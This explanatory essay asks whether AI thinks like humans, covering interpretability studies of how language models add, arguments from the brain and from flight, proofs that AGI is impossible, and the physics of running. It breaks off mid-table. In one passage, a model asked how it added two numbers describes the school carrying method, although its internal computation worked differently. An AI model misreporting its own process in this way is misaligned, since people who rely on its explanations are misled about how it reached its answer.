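# Whether AI will think like humans, and what comparisons with the brain can show

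## What would it mean for an AI to think differently from a human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do mental work, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or writing software. Humans are the only familiar example of a mind that can do all of this, so people often reason from the human brain when they argue about how capable AI can become. Some expect machines to have the same limits as people. Others regard the brain as one of many possible designs and see no reason why a different design should share its weaknesses.

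Much of the argument is about whether machines think "like us", a phrase that combines three questions: whether an AI system can do the same things as a person, whether it does them by the same process, and whether it has the same limits. Answering one doesn't answer the others. If someone calls a chatbot humanlike because it writes good essays, their evidence is about ability. Someone who replies that it "only predicts text" is making a claim about process, which doesn't address what the system can or cannot do.

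*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the reply is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, though he does say that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. He also raised the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He thought this objection was very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. His answer is reasonable for judging what a machine can do, but it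 doesn't help explain how the machine does it or what its limits are.

### One sum, three ways of doing it

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, offered a way to keep these questions apart. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) argued that scientists need to understand the nervous system at several "nearly independent" levels of description. He listed four, but the version that became standard has three. The definitions here follow He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want researchers to apply the levels to artificial networks as well as brains. The computational level is the problem the system solves, meaning which output it should give for which input. Despite its name, this level leaves out how the system computes anything. The algorithmic level is the procedure the system uses, including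 how it encodes information. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

The usual illustration is a cash register. At the computational level, its work is described only by the theory of addition. The course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* list the rules of that theory: the rule of zero, commutativity (the order of the numbers makes no difference), associativity (their grouping makes no difference) and inverses. These rules don't involve digits or carrying, which are part of the procedure for adding decimal numerals. With Roman numerals, the steps would be different.

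To add 36 and 59, a child who has learnt the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. A pocket calculator commonly stores each decimal digit as a pattern of on-off signals, and its circuits also add the units first and carry to the tens. The child and the calculator therefore follow quite similar procedures, although a brain and a silicon chip have almost nothing in common physically.

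A neural network can instead differ from a human in the procedure it uses. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, examines the inside of one of the company's large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. The paper describes two paths that run in parallel when the model adds 36 and 59. One estimates the total, and the other works out the last digit exactly. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 can only be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide.

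Other models seem to add by something like rotation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three mid-sized LLMs all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% of them right. The models represented each number as a position on a line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle of period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, so turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b ends at the angle for a + b, just as a clock hand that moves three hours and then four has moved seven. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of related work by that interpretability company, the number 17 sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on the circle of period 5, 7 on the circle of period 10 and 17 on the circle of period 100. The model adds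 the two numbers separately on each circle, and the results together identify one total.

A language model can use its addition machinery on questions that don't look like arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, works out which month comes six months after August. A person might count through the months or picture the year as a ring. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It also represents the months in a ring-shaped code, but does not use the ring to do the sum. When the researchers copied part of the internal activity from the months question into an ordinary addition problem, the model's answer tended to shift to 14.

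Researchers still dispute how far this counts as a procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite competing work in which researchers argue that LLMs do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb and no definite algorithm, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the choice between algorithm and pattern matching as a long-standing question. Some findings are also closer to the method taught in school, such as the evidence cited in *Close enough?* (2026) of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Anthropic warns that its own method of analysis captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

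The difference from human thinking is sometimes smaller. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the symptoms of a woman thirty weeks pregnant, including severe abdominal pain, a headache and nausea, and had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. A model could reach that answer through a shallow association between words, and the answer alone would not show whether it had. Tracing the model's internal activity showed that it had proceeded roughly as a doctor does. The symptoms activated an internal code for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, along with codes for rival diagnoses. The preeclampsia code then activated codes for the signs that would confirm it.

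Limits depend on the procedure as well as on the problem. A child adding may forget to carry, while a calculator may run out of digits on its display. *Close enough?* describes an account of LLM addition in which noise can push an internal carry signal over a boundary between digits, so that when a model gets a large sum wrong, such as one with ten-digit numbers, the error tends to be "off-by-one". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that on the months task, Llama-3.1-8B was right every time when the number of the starting month plus the number of months to add came to 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time over the whole set, with totals up to 96. Feucht and colleagues found that the model often added correctly but failed to turn the total back into a month. On questions such as "twenty months after October", even where the model gave the wrong month, the correct total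 (here 30) was present inside it in 63% of their tests. The figures describe one small model that answers without written working, and better models may have no trouble with the task. Still, one would not have guessed this type of failure from watching people, because a person who can go round the calendar once can go round it again.

### Neurons, units and language models

The physical machinery differs too, though it is easy to exaggerate or understate how much. A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from many other neurons through branching fibres. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse to other neurons. Each pulse is all or nothing, so the information seems to lie largely in how often the neuron fires.

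An artificial unit is a piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A common choice for f returns zero when the total is negative and otherwise returns the total unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and 1, and a constant of 0, the total and the output are both 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −2 and the output is 0. The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not one straight line, because otherwise any number of layers of units could be replaced by a single weighted sum.

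*The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Čevora, 2019) compares neurons with the units of artificial neural networks. Both combine signals from many sources, transform the result nonlinearly and pass it on, and a neuron's firing rate is a continuous quantity, much like a unit's output. But a unit leaves out much of what a neuron does. A neuron can perform the combining step many times within its branches, it responds to the timing of its inputs, it tires, and hormones alter its behaviour. Čevora thinks engineers can make up for some of this by using more units, and concludes that the likeness between neurons and units is a poor guide to what AI can achieve. That likeness is separate from how closely whole networks track the activity of whole brains, which researchers measure directly.

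An LLM contains billions of weights, which are random before training. Developers feed the network a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, said on WBUR's radio series *Brainwaves* that after "this morning for breakfast, I ate", a bowl of oatmeal should get a high probability and a pile of children's blocks a very low one. The process repeats for weeks or months, over much of the text on the internet.

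Further training on conversations turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for results instead of showing it what to copy. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training makes whatever led to a good score more likely. Nobody writes down a method for adding 36 and 59 at any stage. The model acquires its own methods, and its developers have to investigate what they are.

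After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Any new information has to come through the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once, including its own earlier output. The model can use a fact from the start of a conversation as long as that fact remains in the window. A person's brain, by contrast, keeps changing with experience. Mitchell thinks that people also predict words, and are good at it, but that they "have a lot more going on".

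### General intelligence, degree and kind

Forecasts about AI often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Almost every part of that definition is disputed. The standard could be the work of an average adult or that of the best specialist in every field. Some people would also require physical skill, or the ability to learn a new job from experience. Others doubt that human intelligence is itself general. Two forecasters could therefore give very different dates for AGI while expecting the same AI systems in the same years. The usual definition specifies only what work a system can do, which puts it at Marr's computational level, so a system could meet it with procedures that no human has ever used.

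Claims that AI will surpass people need one more distinction, between differences in degree and differences in kind. Two systems differ in degree if one does the same things as the other, only faster or better. They differ in kind if one can do things the other could never do. A calculator that instantly adds two ten-digit numbers differs from a child only in degree, since the child could add them more slowly with a pencil. Differences in degree can still be enormous. Nobody will ever finish a calculation by hand if it would take ten thousand years, but only because they lack the time. Turing argued that any digital computer with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, can mimic any other, so computers differ from one another in degree. It is much harder to say whether that reasoning extends to brains. But an unfamiliar procedure does not amount to a difference in kind of ability,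 since Llama's method of adding with circles gives the same totals as the child's columns.

### Whether submarines swim

Some of the disagreement over whether machines can think is about words. In a conference talk, *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) complained that the founders of his field had confused everyone by comparing machines with humans. He said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He aimed the remark at Turing, which was a little unfair because Turing had also called the question too meaningless to deserve discussion.

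Everyone agrees that a submarine moves through water under its own power, using a propeller instead of limbs. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing about either machine from this choice of words. "Thinking" is an even looser word than "swimming". Mitchell told WBUR that it is not really a scientific term and that people's notion of it has changed dramatically over time, often in response to AI. Many people once thought of it as a chain of conscious logical steps, and early researchers built AI on that model without much success.

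Deciding whether an LLM "thinks" would leave many questions open, just as we can decide whether a submarine "swims" without knowing how deep it goes, what drives it, or at what pressure its hull gives way. Two people who disagree about whether an LLM "thinks" when it adds 36 and 59 may agree that it combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit to get 95. They then have nothing left to test. If they instead disagree about which problems such a system will be able to solve, whether it will solve them as a person would, or what will stop it, they expect different results, and evidence can favor one view over the other.

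## What can a comparison between brains and machines prove?

When people reason from the brain to AI, they usually point to features the two share and infer that the machine will have another feature of the brain. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. Such arguments never make their conclusions certain, but some give good reason to believe them and others give none.

### What makes an analogy good

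In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and spin on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, sets out this argument in a type of table that Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, introduced in 1966. One column lists facts about the Earth and the other lists matching facts about Mars, so each row is a similarity between the planets. The argument also depends on how the facts within a column are related, for instance whether having a moon helps a planet to support life. The similarities are real, but they give little reason to expect life on Mars unless the shared features have something to do with life on Earth.

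Counting the similarities between two things doesn't show whether they are alike in some further way. Bartha cites an example in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with flocking.

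Hesse therefore set three conditions for such an inference. The two things must resemble each other in observable ways, the features they share must be causally connected to the inferred feature, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat with a fluid, which doesn't appear or disappear as it flows. When they discovered that heat can appear or disappear, Hesse thought they had to give up the comparison, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

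Bartha thinks these conditions are slightly too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity people made in laboratories, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would also attract lightning, and he asked for an experiment. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to attraction by metal points. Bartha instead sets two requirements. In the familiar case, the shared features must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection to the inferred one. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

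The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad, because each analogy depends on particular facts. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he concluded that they were mountain tops. His analogy with mountains on Earth worked because light and shadow behave the same way in both places. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal rule for analogies. Their other disagreements matter little for AI, since both would ask for a reason to think that whatever produces a feature in one case also operates in the other.

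People have trouble with long telephone numbers, but this is no evidence that an LLM will, even though brains and LLMs both consist of many simple units and learn by changing the strength of connections. People lose the digits because they have a small working memory, the store of information that a mind keeps active while it works on a task. An LLM has the whole number in its context window, though it may still copy the number wrongly for other reasons.

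### What birds showed about aeroplanes

People arguing about AI use the brain in four ways: to show that something is possible because the brain already does it (an existence proof), to find design ideas, to estimate a quantity, such as how much computing power a mind needs, and to predict a specific trait, such as a particular weakness. Each use requires more knowledge than the one before. The history of flight has examples of all four kinds of comparison.

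Birds were an existence proof that something heavier than air can fly, and people could see this without understanding how birds did it. But an existence proof shows only the minimum that is possible. Aeroplanes can fly faster than any bird and carry three hundred passengers.

Birds were also a good source of ideas. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms*, a forum post that defends comparing AI with the brain, says the Wright brothers studied birds at length. They contributed to simple models of lift, the upward force on a wing as air flows past it, and tested these in wind tunnels before building new gliders. A borrowed idea can be wrong without doing much harm, because the engineer still has to test it. Other people drew worse lessons. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, quotes an account of observers who watched buzzards glide without moving their wings. Few of them seem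 to have realised that air can rise, and they guessed that the birds were drawing some essence of "upness" from it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, also used birds to estimate a quantity. He compared the power-to-weight ratio of early engines with that of bird muscle. The figures show engines improving steadily and aeroplanes arriving at about the time that engines caught up with birds. He concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. The fit is striking, but the data have gaps, and he already knew when flight had arrived when he chose what to measure. The comparison is also helped by a shared task, since birds and aeroplanes both have to hold up their weight in the same air. Without a shared task, there would be little reason to expect the same ratio to matter for both.

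Birds were least reliable as a guide to the specific traits of flying machines. A bird flaps its wings to produce both lift and thrust, whereas successful aeroplanes get lift from a fixed wing and thrust from a propeller. Birds also have light, hollow bones, from which someone could have predicted correctly that flying machines would have to be light, or wrongly that they would have hollow bones. Knowing in advance which prediction was right would have required a theory of flight, and someone with a good enough theory would hardly have needed to study birds. A similar problem arises with legs and wheels.

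### Three arguments from flight

Kokotajlo mainly disputes the argument that powerful AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He replies that evolution would have made the brain that way even if a simple design could do the job. If a plain neural network ten times the size of a human brain were enough, evolution still couldn't easily have used it, because a brain that big would need ten times the energy and would make birth harder. Evolution also couldn't easily have provided ten times the experience, because a longer childhood gives an animal more chances to die before it reproduces. Clever shortcuts and built-in instincts would be a better solution, and evolution has had millions of generations to find them.

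One can put the point in terms of probability. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis:

strength of evidence = P(complex brain, if AI is hard to build) / P(complex brain, if AI is easy to build)

If the brain would almost certainly be complex under either hypothesis, the ratio is close to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should still think so after learning that the brain is complex.

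This doesn't show that the complexity is unnecessary for intelligence. Kokotajlo accepts that an argument from a property of the brain can be sound if it shows that powerful AI needs the property and that engineers won't soon find a way to supply it. His example is learning from little data, which people do much better than the AI systems of 2021. He outlines an argument that AI would need this ability to manage a company or lead an army, where examples are few and mistakes can do serious damage, and that making networks bigger wouldn't provide it. He calls this a good argument but isn't persuaded, because he suspects someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency and control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and inventors soon solved the problem of control. He considers the comparison with flight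 weak evidence because it is a single case, and he would like to see a survey of other inventions with counterparts in nature.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI with flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay from about 2020, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He likens the AI research that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to the engine that finally made aeroplanes possible. He expects deep learning to transform the world as aeroplanes did. But he compares human-level intelligence to the moon, which no aeroplane can reach, however good it gets. Getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that if the Earth were several times wider, its gravity might have been too strong for chemical rockets to escape, and that we can't yet do the equivalent calculation for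 AI.

Brooks says openly that he held the belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit. The analogy explains his view very well but adds almost no evidence for it, because it assumes that human-level intelligence is more like the moon than like a distant airport, which is the point in dispute. A reader commenting under the essay also points out a difference between the moon and AI. There is only empty space between the Earth and the moon, but one would expect many useful systems with parts of what a mind has between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI. The reader suggests comparing AI with the chemistry of living things, which people once thought required a vital force and which chemists then learned to reproduce bit by bit.

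Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use flight to warn against predicting traits. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines somebody who has seen brains but never computers, and who knows that a neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after firing because it has to move millions of potassium ions through its membrane. They might suppose that any small computing element would need a similar rest, since evolution would have found a faster one if it could. But some transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can operate at 800 gigahertz, which is about 800 million times faster. Ordinary chips run far below that speed but still millions of times faster than neurons.

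This illustrates Bartha's requirement. The delay in a neuron comes from ions and membranes, which a transistor doesn't have, so the inference fails. But a machine made of transistors doesn't necessarily think 800 million times faster than a person, because it may need many more steps to do the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that some facts about birds help with aerodynamics, but they still say that AI will turn out to work "in a completely different way" from a brain. The examples can't support that, because losing a reason to expect a similarity when an analogy fails doesn't give us a reason to expect a difference. Researchers had to look inside the model to discover that an LLM resembles a doctor in the case of preeclampsia, and also to discover the unfamiliar way LLMs add.

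### From a brain to a computer

The brain is most useful in these debates as an existence proof. A human brain is a physical object that can do all the intellectual work people do, so matter can be arranged to do that work. Few people deny this unless they think the mind depends on something that isn't physical.

This is not yet an argument from analogy, because it contains no claim about machines. People usually want to go on to conclude that a computer could do the same work, or even that engineers could build such a computer with existing methods. Each conclusion has critics who claim mathematical support for their objections.

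In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that no computer could ever equal human intelligence. They accept that intelligence comes from the brain and nervous system, but say that engineering it would require emulating that system in software, which would in turn require a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They hold that no such model can exist, because the brain is a complex system. By this they mean, roughly, that one can't average its behaviour over time and place without losing information, and that what it does next depends on much more than its last few states. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples. In a review, Simon (2023) calls the claim about modelling complex systems the linchpin of the book, and Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument in their second edition.

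William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that the book confuses the claim that nobody currently knows how to model such systems with the claim that nobody ever could. Mathematicians can sometimes prove the stronger kind of claim. Turing, for example, showed that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in this strict sense, but Rapaport finds no proof of that kind in the book. They admit that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants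 invented it.

The assumption that AGI requires emulating the brain is even easier to dispute. In Rapaport's terms, a machine simulates a person's behaviour if it produces the same results by any procedure, and emulates that behaviour if it also follows the same procedure. AGI, as most people define it, requires only the same results. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Engineers also built steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves count as complex systems, without being able to predict everything that happens inside them.

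Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its errors grow exponentially. This makes it hard to predict what a particular brain will do next week. Weather forecasts have the same problem, but a simulation that has drifted from the actual weather still produces realistic storms. An artificial mind would only have to produce sensible thoughts, not match those of a particular person, and Rapaport notes that human intelligence itself covers a range. He also asks why an AI should have to be perfect when people aren't. A self-driving car, for example, could be worth having if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even though nobody could prove mathematically that it would never crash.

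In their book, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport says that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, although he denies that it understands what it says. In 2024 he also thought that LLMs lacked a real ability to remember, reason or plan. But he objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that one method falls short, just as a ladder is too short to reach the moon but a rocket can get there. Brooks uses the same comparison to argue for pessimism about current methods. The two arguments are compatible, since a method can fail without the goal being impossible.

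### From possible to buildable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant everything that Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a suitable program exists. They deny that anyone could find it by training a machine on human behaviour. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

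Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real one. She can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than guessing:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

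Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 5, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), where n measures how complex the situations are. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia may sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as her chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than that.

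Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. If n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Like most such results, their conclusion relies on the widely held belief that a large family of problems, known as NP-hard, has no fast general solution.

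The proof shows that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that a computer scientist had already shown to be intractable. That problem involves strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to decide which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If the method kept failing over many runs, there almost certainly isn't one. Since the problem has no fast solution, Dr Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

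From this, van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and say they seem human until someone tests them carefully. They also rule out building a mind one ability at a time, since anyone who could build the parts and join them quickly would have solved the whole problem quickly.

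Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, thinks the proof contains a mistake. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that nothing in the proof depends on human behaviour. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to label them, but neural networks learned to do this over a decade ago. The same reasoning would also make it intractable to learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium grey.

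According to Guerzhoy, the proof's error is that it uses one symbol for two things. In the informal description, the symbol stands for the pattern that connects situations with human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work for human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, the rules of chess exclude most of the moves that someone learning to predict play would otherwise have to consider. Finding the shortest route through many cities is very hard in general, but it is easy if all the cities lie along one road. Nobody has described the structure of human behaviour precisely enough to show whether it is an easy case or a hard one.

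A defender of the proof could say that people can carry out any algorithm, including those that produce unpredictable patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads, because working memory is too small. They would have to write down the steps. Learning may become much easier if the training data include those steps, but without them the task becomes artificial, like learning to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning system to favour some patterns over others. Certain networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of images, and some other design might suit human behaviour.

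His objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof then shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to behave like people, and van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that careful tests will keep finding differences. The task in their proof also differs from building AGI. Dr Ingenia succeeds only when her program does something a person might do, whereas an AGI could work in ways no person would.

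### Is the brain a computer?

Both disputes involve the idea that the brain computes, which some scientists object to. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", referring to artificial neural networks. Earlier comparisons of the brain with telephone switchboards and radio tubes also failed. But researchers who study both brains and computers were more hopeful. They told the magazine's readers that biology suggests ways to improve artificial networks and that the networks serve as models for understanding the brain. The analogy can succeed as a source of ideas in this way even if Cobb is right about the wiring.

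The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a more basic objection in *Brains as Computers: Metaphor, Analogy, Theory or Fact?* (2022). For him, a computer is a machine that someone can program, and it isn't clear who programs a brain. He regards it as a metaphor to say that evolution does, or that the brain programs itself when it learns. He also thinks that neuroscientists rarely make an explicit comparison of similarities and differences that anyone could check. Instead, they say that the brain "computes" where a sound comes from, or ask how it "implements" an "algorithm", and then find it hard to say what these words mean in terms of cells. Many of the words, such as "memory" and "calculation", described human minds before people applied them to machines. So when scientists apply them to the brain, they can seem to have explained thinking when they have only redescribed it.

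Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap replied in the same year with *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, which says that the two sides mean different things by "computer". In computer science, a computer is any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, and a brain is literally a computer in that sense. In everyday speech and in many other academic fields, a computer is a manufactured device that turns inputs into outputs one step after another, and brains are not much like that. Richards and Lillicrap would like researchers to say which meaning they intend and drop the argument.

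Their definition clears up much confusion, but it doesn't complete the argument from the brain to AGI. A person with enough paper and time could carry out any computer program by hand, so in that sense a brain can do whatever a computer can. The argument depends on the reverse, that a computer can do whatever a brain can. This would be true if a computer could calculate, closely enough, every brain process that matters for thinking. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that it could, but Landgrebe and Smith deny it. Nobody has proved that it could, or found a brain process that a computer demonstrably couldn't calculate.

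## What does the comparison with a running leg show?

People sometimes argue about the limits of AI and humans by comparing a brain that thinks to a leg that runs. Every leg has a top speed. Perhaps anything that runs has such limits, in which case anything that thinks will have limits much like ours. Or the limits may be specific to legs. A wheel can cover the same ground without a leg's top speed, so a machine that thinks differently from a brain might escape the brain's limits.

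Both conclusions depend on why legs are limited. Physiologists have worked out much of the answer by experiment.

### Why sprinters can't go faster

Peter Weyand, who studies the mechanics of running, tested why some people run faster than others in *Faster top running speeds are achieved with greater ground forces* (2000). He and his colleagues had 33 people run as fast as they could on a treadmill that measured how hard their feet pushed on it. Top speeds ranged from 6.2 to 11.1 metres per second. The fast runners took about as long as the slow ones to swing a leg forward, but they pushed harder on the ground. Relative to body weight, the fastest runner pushed 1.26 times as hard as the slowest.

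It may seem odd that pushing down helps a runner go forward. The reason is that gravity acts all the time, while a sprinter's feet touch the ground only about half the time. Each foot lands once in a full stride, and the two pushes together have to balance gravity over the whole stride:

2 × F × t = t + s

Here F is the average upward push in body weights, t is the time one foot spends on the ground, and s is the time it spends in the air. A faster runner passes over the foot in less time, so t gets shorter and F has to rise. If t is 0.108 seconds and s is 0.34 seconds, F is about 2.1 body weights.

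This made strength look like the limit, but runners' legs can push harder than they do at top speed. In *The biological limits to running speed are imposed from the ground up* (2010), Weyand, Sandell and colleagues asked seven athletes to hop on one leg as fast as they could. Their legs pushed with 2.71 body weights on average, compared with 2.08 in running. The hopping foot also stayed on the ground longer, for 0.160 seconds instead of 0.108. The athletes also ran backwards. They were much slower, but each foot spent almost exactly as long on the ground as in forward running. Weyand and his colleagues concluded that the limit is the minimum time a leg needs to apply a large force. A news release from Weyand's university, SMU, attributes this to how fast muscle fibres contract.

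The formula gives a rough idea of how much speed faster muscle would add. If runners could push as hard as hoppers, t could fall to about 0.077 seconds. With the same swing time and the same distance covered during each contact, they would go 40% faster. Usain Bolt reached nearly 45 km/h, so a runner like him might reach 63 km/h, which is within the researchers' projection of 56 to 64 km/h.

The evidence for contact time is good, but it comes from few people, and the final link to muscle fibres is inferred. Researchers also disagree about force. *Effects of running velocity on running kinetics* cites findings that peak vertical force has little influence on speed, and notes that Weyand's group had expected a difference larger than 26%.

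### How fast anyone can walk

The limit on walking involves much less biology. A walker vaults over each leg in turn, so the hips move along an arc with the foot at its centre. Some force has to pull the body down to keep it on that arc. In the simplest model only gravity does this. The force needed is mv²/L, where m is the walker's mass, v the speed and L the length of the leg, and gravity supplies mg. Walking is therefore possible only while

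mv²/L ≤ mg, which means v²/(gL) ≤ 1

On Earth g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a leg 0.9 metres long, the feet leave the ground if v exceeds √(9.81 × 0.9), or about 3 metres per second, which is nearly 11 km/h.

The mass cancels out, and the formula has no term for muscle or bone, so a steel robot that vaulted over stiff legs of the same length would have the same top walking speed as a person.

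People start running well before they reach this limit. In *Effect of reduced gravity on the preferred walk-run transition speed*, Kram, Domingo and Ferris (1997) found that nine volunteers preferred to switch at 1.98 metres per second on average. Hreljac, Arata and colleagues (2001) put the range across many studies at 1.89 to 2.16 metres per second. Away from a treadmill there is no single switching speed. Baker, Long and Srinivasan (2025), in *Realistic overground gait transitions are not sharp*, gave 14 people a fixed time to cover 800 or 2,400 metres on a track. When they needed to average between about 2.2 and 2.6 metres per second, they mixed walking and running in 90% of the trials, as one would expect if they were saving energy. Someone who took 2 metres per second as the limit of walking would underestimate it by a third, and could just as easily underestimate a mind by taking what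 it usually does as the most it can do.

Kram and his colleagues also held their volunteers up with stretched rubber springs to imitate weaker gravity. People switched to running at lower speeds, as the formula predicts. But at a tenth of normal gravity they still preferred to walk at speeds where v²/(gL) was above 1, which is impossible in the model. *The preferred walk to run transition speed in actual lunar gravity*, by De Witt, Edwards and Scott-Pandorf, found the same in six of eight people. The likely explanation is that swinging arms and legs also press the body down, an effect that is small on Earth but large when gravity is weak. The formula is correct for a weight on a stiff, massless leg, but people are built differently.

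A person who needs to go faster than walking allows can run, using the same legs in a different way. In Marr's terms, this changes the procedure without changing the machinery.

### What wheels gain and lose

The table compares speeds and energy costs. Energy is in kilojoules for each kilogram of traveller and each kilometre.

| Traveller | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 5 km/h | 3 |
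| Person running steadily | 11 km/h | 3.3 |
| Cheetah in a chase | 63–68 km/h | about 12 |
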